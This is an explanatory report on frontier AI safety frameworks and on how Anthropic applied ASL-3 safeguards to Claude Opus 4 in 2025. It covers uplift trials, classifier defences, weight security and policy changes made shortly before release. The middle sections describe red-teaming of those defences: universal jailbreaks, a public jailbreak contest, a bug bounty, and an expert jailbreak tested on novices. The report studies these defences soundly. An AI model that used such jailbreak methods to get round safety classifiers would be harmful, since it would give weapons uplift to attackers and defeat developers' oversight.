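# How AI developers acted when models first reached their declared capability thresholds

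## What safety frameworks promise when a model nears a danger threshold

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's public policy on how it will look for extremely dangerous capabilities in its most advanced models and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. METR, the nonprofit that introduced the concept of these frameworks, compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that developers most often worry about biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Many developers group biological weapons with chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons under the abbreviation CBRN.

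The core promise of a safety framework is that the developer will apply stronger safeguards to any model that reaches a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability the developer names in advance. Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind with the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework (FSF), which it dates to 17 May 2024.

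Four days later, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They agreed to publish a framework before the next summit, in France. Each framework would name thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation, and explain how the company would keep risks below them. In the extreme case where a company could not do so, it would not develop or deploy the model at all. The companies also agreed to explain publicly any changes to their approach.

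The commitments were voluntary, and each company wrote its own thresholds. At the same summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, but in 2025 the companies' own thresholds still governed releases. METR counts four companies that signed the commitments later and twelve that had published a framework by December 2025. Laws in California and the European Union now refer to such frameworks.

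### From threshold to release

The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, compares thresholds based on the computing power used in training, the estimated probability and size of a disaster, and what a model can do. Computing power is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, since better algorithms can produce a risky model with less of it. The probability of disaster would be the most direct guide, but nobody has the historical data to estimate it well. Most companies have settled on capabilities as a compromise. The Forum argues for setting thresholds early because protections against the gravest misuse can take a long time to build, and because a company without thresholds would decide each case ad hoc.

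The thresholds for weapons are defined by uplift, the extra help a model gives someone attempting a harmful task, compared with other available tools. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a model reaches the CBRN-3 threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. Anthropic measures that help against the online resources of 2023 and assumes the attacker has funding and up to a year to work. OpenAI's comparable threshold uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline. Google DeepMind (2025), in version 2.0 of its framework, calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). A model reaches the comparable CCL if it gives an actor with few resources a substantial increase in the ability to cause a mass casualty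 event. These definitions are similar, but a model could meet one without meeting another.

The developers then test the model. OpenAI's biology tests cover the stages of making a biological weapon, from first idea to release, and include questions on troubleshooting laboratory work. Anthropic has also run uplift trials, in which novices attempt a task with the model's help. Both companies try to test a version of the model that rarely refuses, because an attacker may find a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model to give answers it was trained to withhold. Even so, OpenAI treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, because users keep finding ways to get more out of it.

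Company officials then decide whether the model has reached the threshold. If it has, the developer needs two kinds of safeguard. Deployment safeguards limit what users can get from the model by training it to refuse, filtering its answers, banning accounts, and vetting customers. Security safeguards protect the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's protections, so even good filters help little if security is poor. Finally, the developer releases the model, usually with a system card or model card that reports its tests and safeguards.

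### Why the first crossing is a test

As long as its models stay below every threshold, a developer can argue that they are safe because they lack the dangerous capabilities. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that its models' limitations had until then given it confidence that they were safe to deploy. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) makes the same reasoning a rule, under which a model that reaches none of the listed levels poses an acceptable risk. This argument requires little of a developer, which must pay for the tests but can release the product unchanged and on schedule if the results are low.

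Once a model passes the threshold, the developer must make a safeguards argument, showing that its protections will prevent a model capable of real damage from being misused or stolen, or from behaving harmfully. Under the ASL-3 Standard, the third level of protection in Anthropic's policy, the company must show that attackers with realistic resources are highly unlikely to extract dangerous help consistently, and that it will find and repair breaches quickly. It must also protect the weights against criminal groups, terrorists and corporate spies, which it expects to occupy roughly 5 to 10 percent of its employees. If it cannot show all this, it must restrict deployment and further scaling, though it may use quicker interim measures that give the same assurance. As a last resort, it must withdraw the model or delete the weights.

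A company that has never had a model near a danger threshold has had to do almost nothing to keep the promise in its safety framework. A "crossing" here is any case in which a developer says that a model has reached a threshold or that it cannot rule this out. At the first crossing, keeping the promise can mean delaying a launch while competitors go ahead. No one can tell before then whether the promise constrains the company.

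The inability argument also fails gradually. Anthropic (2026), explaining a later rewrite of its policy, described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic also supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such work was finished. In that zone, a company's response depends heavily on what its framework requires when the risk is uncertain.

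### What sets the safeguards in motion

The frameworks in force when the first crossings came, in the spring and summer of 2025, gave different answers.

To keep its ordinary safeguards under its framework, Anthropic had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold even after foreseeable improvements by outsiders, such as better prompting or further training. Otherwise, it had to act as though the model had passed the threshold. In a footnote, Anthropic anticipated a substantial period in which it could not show that models were close to a threshold but still could not rule out the risk. Applying a threshold's safeguards because the risk cannot be ruled out, without concluding that the model has reached the threshold, is a precautionary activation. Anthropic made one in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4.

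OpenAI requires safeguards once its Safety Advisory Group, a body of company leaders, finds that a model has reached a High or Critical capability level. Automated tests have "indicative thresholds", scores that suggest a model may have reached a level. The group weighs the results with all the other evidence, and can decide that the model has reached the level, decide that it has not, or ask for deeper study. A High model significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A Critical model opens a new kind of threat, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards while developing it. OpenAI had not yet specified the safeguards for Critical models, and promised to halt further development of any such model until it had.

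Version 2 of OpenAI's framework has no general equivalent of Anthropic's default for doubtful cases, although OpenAI commits to start work on safeguards once a model looks likely to cross a threshold. In practice, OpenAI has done more than the framework requires. In July 2025 it chose to treat ChatGPT Agent as High in biology, and in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) it said it could not rule out the Critical level for a model named Astra.

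Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each critical capability level (CCL). A test result that reaches this threshold means the model may reach the CCL before the next round of tests. The company must then assess how close the model is to the CCL and draw up a response plan, which a corporate governance body must approve. Most plans will involve safeguards, but a plan can also put deployment on hold or, if the model is still far from the CCL, only add more testing. Google DeepMind must make a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, only when a model reaches the CCL itself.

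A hypothetical case shows how far these rules can diverge. A developer gives a new model 100 questions on laboratory work with dangerous pathogens. Its specialists decided beforehand that a score below 60 would show that the model was of no real use to a novice, while a higher score would be only a warning. The model scores 68. In a small trial, novices with the model write better plans than novices with a search engine, but every plan contains a mistake that would have ruined the attempt.

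Beyond pointing to the flawed plans, Anthropic would have to show that better prompting or further training could not soon remove the mistakes, which would be hard to argue given a score of 68. It would have to apply the ASL-3 safeguards before release, even if nobody there believed that the model had crossed the threshold. It would also have to check that the model was safely below the next threshold.

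If OpenAI's indicative threshold were 60, the score would trigger a review by the Safety Advisory Group. The group could treat the flawed plans as evidence that the model falls short of High, order a larger trial, or find that the model is High. OpenAI must have safeguards ready before release only if the group finds that the model is High.

If Google DeepMind's alert threshold were 60, the result would lead the company to draw up a response plan. If the experts thought the model was still some way from the critical capability level, the company could release it with whatever safeguards the plan contained and would not have to produce a safety case.

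Cautious officials could reach the same outcome under all three rules. But when it was unclear whether a model had reached the threshold, Anthropic's rule required safeguards, while the other two left the decision to a committee's judgement. Anthropic later conceded that acting under this uncertainty had left it with a weak case for persuading other companies and governments to act as well.

METR notes that xAI's framework, unlike most others, relies heavily on quantitative benchmark scores.

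### Three questions for every case

Each time a model crosses a threshold, an outsider can ask whether the developer published the documents it had promised, had the safeguards in place when they were due, and let the promised reviewers see the evidence before the decision. The answers depend on what each company had committed to do.

| | Anthropic, RSP 2.2 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, FSF 2.0 |
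|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Summaries of its capability and safeguards reports on deployment | For major deployments, the tests, results and reasoning; for models beyond High, the safeguards too | Information for governments if a model at a CCL poses an unmitigated and material risk |
| Safeguards due | Before release; ASL-3 security also before training a model of equal or greater capability | Misuse safeguards before external deployment; security controls during development | Safety case approved before general availability; security levels recommended |
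| Reviewers | CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer decide; Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the reports before release | Safety Advisory Group recommends; CEO or a delegate decides; Board may reverse | Corporate governance bodies, such as the AGI Safety Council |

Publication is the easiest of the three to check, because it only requires seeing whether a document appeared by the launch date. But developers did not all promise the same degree of disclosure. Google DeepMind's disclosure clause covers governments and perhaps other organisations, and does not mention a report to the public. Google did promise public transparency when it signed the Seoul commitments, but these allow exceptions for sensitive commercial information. OpenAI may also redact or summarise what it publishes.

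Promises about safeguards are harder to verify. Outsiders can attack a filter that a company has announced to see whether it holds, but hardly any can inspect the security around model weights. The standards are also loose, since Anthropic did not specify the number of hours, the level of access or the pass mark for its attack tests, saying that these depend on how well it monitors misuse and how fast it responds.

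Most of the reviewers work for the company. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group and may make decisions without the group's participation. Outside evaluators take part when OpenAI judges that a deployment warrants it and when they are "available and feasible". Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is an external body, but it is told of the decision rather than making it, and the policy lets the company consult outside experts after the decision. Anthropic did promise to commission a third party, about once a year, to check whether it had followed its own procedures. Otherwise, the public usually has to rely on the developer's word that the right people saw the relevant evidence in time.

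### Breaking a rule, reading it narrowly, changing it

A developer's conduct may fall short of what readers of its framework expected for one of three reasons, which deserve different judgements.

A developer breaks its safety framework's rules if, for example, it releases a model above a threshold before the promised safeguards are ready. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to investigate reports of violations and correct them. Anthropic also said it would periodically publish information about them.

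A company reads a rule narrowly when it chooses the plausible meaning that requires the least of it. Google DeepMind's safety case, for instance, is due before "general availability". A company that released a model to millions of people as a preview, and said the safety case was not yet due, would comply with the wording but arguably defeat its purpose. The frameworks mostly leave such disputes to people inside the company. Where Anthropic's text was unintentionally ambiguous, the company would follow the judgement of its CEO or Responsible Scaling Officer and try to clarify the wording in the next version. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework covers a model.

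Developers can legitimately change their rules, since they all described their frameworks as provisional. Anthropic's Board had to approve changes, in consultation with the Trust, and the company had to publish the new text before it took effect. But a change can defeat the purpose of setting thresholds in advance, especially shortly before a release that the old rules would have delayed. OpenAI's framework also allows it to lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, keeps its safeguards stronger than the competitor's and does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. Anthropic reserved a similar option. A company that used such a clause would be following its framework but giving the public less protection than its main promise suggested.

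The frameworks change over time. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), released in July 2026, no longer contains the 2025 trigger in its old form. Google DeepMind's framework is at version 3.1, and OpenAI was revising its own in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Each company's decision should be judged against the version in force on the day the company made it.

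## May 2025: Anthropic applies ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4

Anthropic had already seen its CBRN-3 threshold approaching with the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, Anthropic judged that the model was far enough below the threshold to keep the ASL-2 Standard, the company's ordinary level of protection. An important part of the evidence was an uplift trial in which participants had 12 hours over two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others could also use a version of Claude without safeguards. Outside participants scored an average of 24 percent without the model and 50 percent with it, and Anthropic employees averaged 27 and 57 percent.

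The model therefore raised scores by a factor of about 2.1. Anthropic's threat analysis suggested that the risk would remain acceptable with an uplift of up to 2.8 times, while a fivefold uplift would add significant risk. Nobody in the trial wrote a convincing plan without a critical mistake.

Other results were less reassuring. In one test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet used software tools to work through a long series of virology tasks and scored 69.7 percent. A score below 50 percent would have ruled out the need for ASL-3 safeguards, and one above 80 percent would have suggested they were needed. Because the results were hard to interpret, the team that runs the tests and the team that criticises them went through several rounds of feedback instead of the usual one. Anthropic warned that there was a "substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3 safeguards.

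After that launch, Anthropic decided to put the stronger protections on its next most advanced model even if it had not yet found them necessary. Its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives two reasons. The company wanted the protections ready before a model needed them, and it expected to have to improve them through use. The next most advanced model was Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released on 22 May 2025 with ASL-3 safeguards. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, stayed at ASL-2.

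### The evidence on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the two models reports the results of a new uplift trial. Groups of eight to ten people, hired through the contractors SepalAI and Mercor, had up to two days to draft a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric of key steps.

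| Group | Average score | Uplift over the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 times |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 times |

Opus 4 stayed under the 2.8 line, so the risk was still acceptable on this measure alone, but Anthropic considered the result too close to rule out the need for ASL-3. That caution was reasonable. If the control group had averaged 22 percent instead of 25, the same score of 63 would have meant an uplift of almost 2.9 times. Grading had an even larger effect. Deloitte had updated its rubric since the previous trial, and the new version reduced the uplift from Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 2.1 times to 1.53, a change about twice as large as the gap between Opus 4 and the line.

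No group could have reached the upper line, a fivefold uplift, in this trial because the control group scored 25 percent, and five times that is 125 percent. Only Anthropic's alternative criterion, an average score of 80 percent, could have shown significant additional risk, and the Opus 4 group scored well below that.

Every participant still made critical mistakes, including those who used Opus 4. Anthropic also called such written exercises much weaker evidence than a real attempt, which would depend on practical laboratory skill, access to materials and persistence. It was unsure how uplift in a test translates to the real world. Even so, few other developers had comparable evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), which compared seven companies that July, lists such a trial only for Anthropic.

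Biosecurity specialists from Deloitte also questioned the models over three days. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in certain parts of acquiring a biological weapon. They noted some improvement in Sonnet 4, but not enough to increase the harm. Both models kept making errors that would have stopped many attackers. According to Anthropic, several outside testers reported that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. Anthropic set no pass mark in advance for these expert impressions.

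The strongest evidence that Opus 4 had reached the threshold came from the long virology tasks, which now had two versions. Opus 4 scored 83 percent on one, above the 80 percent line meant to indicate ASL-3 capability, and 72 percent on the other. Anthropic wrote that the scores increased its concern, but it did not explain why it stopped short of finding that the model had crossed the threshold. One possible reason is that only one score passed the line, and both scores used the model's best result in five attempts.

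Other tests suggested the opposite or no longer distinguished Opus 4 from earlier models. Opus 4 beat human experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, well below Anthropic's cutoff of 27 and no better than earlier models. On a multiple-choice virology test, both Opus 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above the average expert.

Sonnet 4's lower scores on the main tests justified treating it differently from Opus 4, but the decision to leave it at ASL-2 also depended on judgement. It scored 55 and 63.5 percent on the virology tasks, in the middle range where Anthropic's rules call for more evidence. The uplift trial used an early version of Sonnet 4 that was probably weaker than the released version. Anthropic planned further tests but did not expect them to change its conclusion.

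The published results on weapons cover only biology, one part of the CBRN-3 threshold. Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own and relied on analysis by the UK AI Security Institute and the US AI Safety Institute, government bodies that test advanced models. The US National Nuclear Security Administration assessed nuclear and radiological risks, but Anthropic does not publish those results.

Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, was blunter than the system card. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, he said that someone could try to synthesise something like COVID and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible".

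### Whether Anthropic had a choice

In its launch announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had "proactively decided" to release Opus 4 under the ASL-3 Standard. It explained that its policy allowed it to "err on the side of caution" and apply stronger safeguards than it was sure a model needed. The system card calls the step precautionary and provisional. These descriptions could easily suggest that Anthropic volunteered for safeguards its policy did not require.

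Anthropic said that it could not rule out ASL-3 risks for Opus 4. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), however, this meant that it could not release the model under ASL-2. Section 3.3 required Anthropic to treat a model as over the threshold unless it could show otherwise. Section 6.1 allowed deployment only if the model was sufficiently far from the thresholds, or if the ASL-3 safeguards were in place and Anthropic had confirmed that the model did not need the next level. Elsewhere in the launch announcement, Anthropic described the higher standard as required for any model that it had not yet found to be sufficiently far below a threshold.

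Some of the policy's wording does support the idea of a voluntary step. Under a footnote to section 3.3, Anthropic may "choose to implement" the safeguards when it cannot rule out a risk. The rule also takes effect when Anthropic determines that it cannot make the required showing, and in May 2025 the company said it was still evaluating Opus 4. One could argue that the assessment had neither succeeded nor failed, but section 6.1 makes no exception for unfinished assessments. Without the ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic would have had to hold the model back until it could complete the showing.

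The ASL-3 safeguards were therefore a condition of releasing Opus 4 in May, but Anthropic had choices about timing. It built the safeguards before it had a model that needed them, and it released Opus 4 before it had finished deciding whether that model did. Preparing early probably spared Anthropic from having to choose between delaying the release and breaking its promise. Opus 4 came out on the same day as Sonnet 4, and nothing in the public record suggests that the safeguards delayed it. The episode is good evidence that Anthropic prepared for its threshold, but it doesn't show much about how the company would act if keeping the promise meant a long delay.

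The word "precautionary" is accurate in that Anthropic had not found that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but it is misleading about what Anthropic was obliged to do. This distinction also affects when Anthropic could remove the safeguards. The launch announcement says that Anthropic may remove them if it concludes that Opus 4 has not passed the threshold, but under the policy, falling just short of the threshold is not enough.

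### Safeguards against misuse

After consulting biosecurity experts, Anthropic concluded that a novice attacker would need dozens of answers from a model over weeks or months. To get them from a model trained to refuse, the attacker would need a universal jailbreak, one that works reliably on many different questions. Anthropic therefore designed its deployment safeguards to make universal jailbreaks rare and short-lived, rather than to block every isolated fact that a user could find elsewhere.

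The main barrier is a set of classifiers, separate language models that read what users send and what Claude writes and block dangerous exchanges in real time. To build them, Anthropic first described which uses were prohibited, which were permissible but close to prohibited ones, and which were plainly harmless. It then generated artificial questions and answers of each kind and trained the classifiers on them to block the prohibited uses and allow the rest.

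At launch, the classifiers covered only biological weapons. Anthropic disclosed this in a footnote to its activation report, while the launch announcement described them as blocking harmful CBRN information in general. Requests for help with chemical weapons were still subject to the model's refusal training and other ASL-2 measures, but not to the new classifiers. Anthropic was considering extending the classifiers to some other weapons.

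Several further measures were meant to catch attacks that got past the classifiers:

- **Offline monitoring:** More powerful classifiers examine conversations afterwards. They can be slower and more accurate because no user is waiting, but they cannot stop an answer as it appears.
- **Bug bounty:** Anthropic pays researchers between $1,500 and $26,000 for reporting a universal jailbreak. According to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, it ran the scheme with the security company HackerOne before the classifiers' public release.
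- **Rapid response:** When Anthropic learns of a jailbreak, it can use a language model to generate many variations and retrain the classifiers on them. It expected most such repairs to take between one and ten days. It also paid outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks.
- **Exemptions:** Some legitimate researchers need answers that the classifiers would block. Anthropic can switch off certain classifiers for organisations whose legitimacy, security and past conduct it has checked, and it continues to monitor their use.

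Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), a redacted version of an internal document, presents the evidence that these defences work. In a public contest, 339 people got past an earlier set of classifiers on the first of eight questions, but only four got past them on all eight, after an average of about 50 hours of work. This shows that universal jailbreaks were hard to find for those classifiers, which covered chemical weapons, but the contest did not test the ones Anthropic released with Opus 4. The released classifiers were smaller and tuned to interrupt fewer legitimate users, and Anthropic acknowledged that they might therefore be less robust.

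Another experiment tested more directly whether a jailbreak would help an attacker. Anthropic divided 24 novices into three equal groups and asked them to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. One group had only internet search, another had a model without safeguards, and the third had a model with safeguards plus a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. The group using the model without safeguards did significantly better than the other two. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet search group, even though Anthropic had given it an extra day because of technical problems. The jailbreak had apparently made the model's answers worse. The result is encouraging but narrow, because each group had only eight people and Anthropic tested only one jailbreak. Anthropic warned against assuming that the result holds for all jailbreaks.

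In tests of the rapid response, retraining the classifiers on variations of known attacks cut the success rate of later attacks in the same collection from 11 percent to about 0.5 percent. The retrained classifiers also blocked more harmless questions. On one set of advanced biology questions, the false alarm rate rose from 17.9 to 21.5 percent.

Anthropic estimated that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak of these defences would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. That is a high failure rate for a barrier against weapons of mass destruction. It is tolerable only if attackers need the model's help for weeks, so that a jailbreak that works for a few days is of little use to them. Anthropic acknowledged that a novice might instead get a good plan quickly and carry it out without the model, but it provisionally left such threats out of its main analysis because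 it thought them less likely.

The policy requires safeguards that make Anthropic "robust to persistent attempts" at misuse. Anthropic took this to mean that it must identify the most likely paths to harm and put significant obstacles in them. It acknowledged that the rule could be read more strictly, as requiring it to guard against every path or stop every attack, but rejected that reading as out of proportion to the benefits. Anthropic thus chose one of the less demanding plausible readings, but it said so and explained why, so outsiders can dispute the choice.

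### Protecting the model weights

Anthropic reported more than 100 new controls for the security half of the standard. Many are common practice at security-conscious companies, such as allowing only approved software to run on employees' computers. Two directly address the theft of model weights.

The first is two-party authorisation. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. Access expires after a limited time. A thief who took over one employee's account would still need a second person's approval to reach the weights.

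Anthropic also began to limit how fast data can leave the computer systems that hold the weights. A large model's weights take up so much space that stealing them at a limited speed would take a long time, which makes the thief more likely to set off an alarm. The company described these limits as preliminary and hoped eventually to make them tight enough that even an attacker deep inside its systems would struggle to copy the weights unnoticed.

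Anthropic reported that 5.2 percent of its employees worked in security or "security-adjacent" roles, near the bottom of the range it expected in its policy. It also listed unfinished work, including reducing exceptions to its controls and ways to bypass them. Eight days before the launch, a policy change took effect that narrowed the range of insiders the standard had to protect against.

Outsiders can verify little of this. Anthropic said auditors had examined the early design of the controls and suggested important improvements, but it did not describe what they found. It also holds general security certificates such as ISO 27001, but these do not show that it meets the ASL-3 Standard. The deployment safeguards are easier to judge, because anyone with access to Claude can try to defeat the classifiers.

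### Whether Anthropic followed its own procedure

Version 2.2 of the policy also specifies who must write documents, who must see them and who must make decisions before a release. The table compares those promises with the launch documents and Anthropic's public log of policy updates. "Shown" means the public can see the document or results. "Asserted" means Anthropic has said it did something but has not published proof. "Not visible" means these sources contain no clear statement either way.

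| Promise | Public record | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Write a Capability Report | Anthropic says that one team completed it and another reviewed it | Asserted |
| Write a Safeguards Report on deployment | Anthropic published a redacted version | Shown |
| Write a Safeguards Report on security | Anthropic published a description of its controls but mentioned no such report | Not visible |
| Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide which standard applies | Anthropic says that they did | Asserted |
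| The same two decide whether the safeguards meet the standard | Anthropic gives the conclusion without saying who reached it | Not visible |
| Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the Capability Report before release | Anthropic says that it shared the report with both | Asserted |
| Board and Trust receive the Safeguards Reports before release | No statement | Not visible |
| Notify a US government body | No statement, though a US government institute tested the model | Not visible |
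| Publish summaries of the reports at deployment | The system card and two documents on safeguards | Shown |
| Rule out the need for ASL-4 | Results for biology and AI research, but not for other weapons | Shown in part |

The record is strongest on publication. Anthropic released a long account of its tests and two documents on its safeguards, which included an argument that its defences were sufficient and a list of their limitations. It withheld some test results, the details of its threat models and its arrangements for models that run on other companies' systems. The policy allows it to remove sensitive information, but two of the deployment standard's seven criteria require Anthropic to show that it has mapped the threats properly and that partners' systems are safe. Outsiders cannot judge whether it met those two criteria without the details it withheld.

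Internal decisions are harder to confirm. According to Anthropic, its Frontier Red Team wrote the Capability Report, its Alignment Stress Testing team criticised it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then chose the standard. The report cautiously used the highest scores that any version of the model had achieved during training. Anthropic did not say when it shared the report with the board and the Trust, but the system card released with the model describes the sharing as already done, which suggests that it happened in time. There is no comparable statement about the Safeguards Reports, though Anthropic may still have shared them. Only someone with access to internal records, such as the promised annual reviewer, could settle the matter.

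Anthropic had promised to notify the US government if a model "requires stronger protections than the ASL-2 Standard". The wording of section 3.3 indicates that the ASL-3 safeguards were compulsory for Opus 4, in which case Anthropic should have given notice. If Anthropic had adopted them voluntarily, it could say that the model did not require them and that no notice was due. The US AI Safety Institute and its British counterpart tested Opus 4 before release, and Anthropic wrote that both "will also receive" a minimally redacted copy of the Capability Report. The US government therefore knew about the model, but whether Anthropic told it that the model needed stronger protection is not on record. Anthropic's log of policy updates, which runs to May 2026, does not mention a notice.

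### Ruling out the next level

Anthropic also had to check that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4. In biology, that meant showing that the model was far from being able to substantially help a state weapons programme with moderate resources.

Anthropic based this conclusion mostly on signs that Opus 4 was little better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet at expert work. One biosecurity expert tested Opus 4 for two days and judged it unlikely to help other experts to a substantially concerning degree. On questions about the creative engineering of harmless organisms, Opus 4 averaged 45 percent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 41 percent, a difference within the margin of error. On four of six demanding computational biology tasks, all the models scored clearly below the level of concern. On the other two, many answers passed the lower threshold. Anthropic thought some high scores came from the models looking up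 or remembering published work, which the tests were not meant to measure.

These results are consistent with one another but more limited than the evidence for ASL-3. Anthropic described its work on the ASL-4 threat as preliminary. It also declined to treat the creative biology questions as strong evidence, because there was no proper human baseline and small gains from one model to the next could hide that a model had crossed an important threshold.

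The evidence was firmer that Opus 4 fell below the threshold for AI research, which is the ability to replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Opus 4 solved an average of 16.6 out of 42 difficult software problems, or about 40 percent, below the 50 percent that Anthropic had set as a warning line. All the Anthropic researchers surveyed agreed that it could not do an entry-level researcher's job on its own.

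### What became of the open question

Anthropic said at launch that it was still evaluating whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 safeguards and might return it to ASL-2. It does not appear to have announced a decision, and the Anthropic log contains neither a decision nor a notice that the safeguards were withdrawn.

By August 2025, Anthropic was focusing on the next level, ASL-4. The *Claude 4.1 System Card*, which accompanied an updated version of Opus 4, lists its main biological tests as attempts to rule out ASL-4, along with some automated ASL-3 tests. As its models became more capable, Anthropic had less reason to establish whether Opus 4 had needed the ASL-3 safeguards.

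In February 2026, Anthropic explained its rewritten policy in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* and said it was still substantially uncertain whether some models had "definitively passed" its thresholds. It did not name Opus 4, but the description fits. The new policy made this question less important for later models. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic now commits to at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological weapons thresholds, whatever its competitors do.

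## Spring 2025: Anthropic changes its policy shortly before the release

Anthropic amended its Responsible Scaling Policy twice in the two months before it released Claude Opus 4. Version 2.1, which took effect on 31 March 2025, dropped Anthropic's 2023 promise to define the next safety level, ASL-4, by the time its models reached ASL-3. Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May, narrowed the range of insiders from whom the ASL-3 Security Standard had to protect model weights. Anthropic released Opus 4 under that standard eight days later.

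Anthropic had already warned, when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that its next model might well need ASL-3 safeguards, so it made both edits knowing that the rules it was changing might soon apply. It published each new text with a changelog, as the policy required, but critics accused it of lowering its requirements just before it would have to meet them.

### The promise to define ASL-4

In the first version of the policy, Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 and wrote that it would "commit to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", and so on for later levels. That way, the next set of rules would always exist before the company had a model that might need them.

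Anthropic wrote in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) that it had "decided not to maintain a commitment to define ASL-N+1 evaluations" by the time it developed ASL-N models. It reasoned that dangerous capabilities do not naturally fall into discrete levels, so keeping the commitment would add needless complexity. Instead, it promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it moved to a higher set of safeguards. Anthropic called the changes minor on its web page summarising the policy's history, where it mentioned the new promise but not the dropped commitment.

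In *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, published on the day of the launch, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2025) accused Anthropic of treating Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model without having publicly defined ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. After the article appeared, Anthropic added that its current policy does define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely answered that Anthropic had originally promised to define both the thresholds and "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model approaching ASL-4, before training an ASL-3 model.

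The two sides used "define" differently. Defining ASL-4 could mean describing the capabilities that require it, choosing the tests that warn of those capabilities, or specifying its protections.

Version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy added CBRN-4, a higher weapons threshold that covers helping state weapons programmes. Under Anthropic's working definition, a model reaches this threshold if it lets a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists approximate a world-class state bioweapons team. A model reaches AI R&D-5, the higher threshold for AI research, if it dramatically accelerates AI progress. Anthropic measures this progress in effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. It estimates that effective compute grew about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024, so two years' progress in one year would mean a roughly thousandfold increase.

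Lovely was right about the tests. Anthropic had stopped specifying them in its policy in October 2024, when it began to require a broader argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. It explained that its most accurate tests changed too often for the Board to approve them in advance. Anthropic tested Opus 4 for signs that it needed ASL-4, but the policy did not require any particular test or pass mark.

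The protections were the least developed part of the policy. For CBRN-4, Anthropic wrote that it expected to require ASL-4 safeguards and would describe them in "a future update". For AI R&D-5, it said it aimed to protect the weights from theft by states, but gave no criteria for showing that it had done so. It still promised to describe the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it.

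This gap weakens Anthropic's answer to Lovely. The term "ASL" had previously referred to both models and safeguards, but in October 2024 the company redefined it to mean only a set of safeguards. In Anthropic's own usage, ASL-4 therefore meant the safeguards it had not yet defined.

Anthropic was entitled to withdraw the promise and did so before the release, so it did not break the policy in force on 22 May. It is harder to say whether Anthropic had already missed the original deadline. If that deadline was the start of training, as Lovely's account implies, a model released in May may well have passed it before 31 March. But Anthropic has not announced a finding that Opus 4 reached the ASL-3 threshold, and the new meaning of "ASL" had made it less clear what the old promise required.

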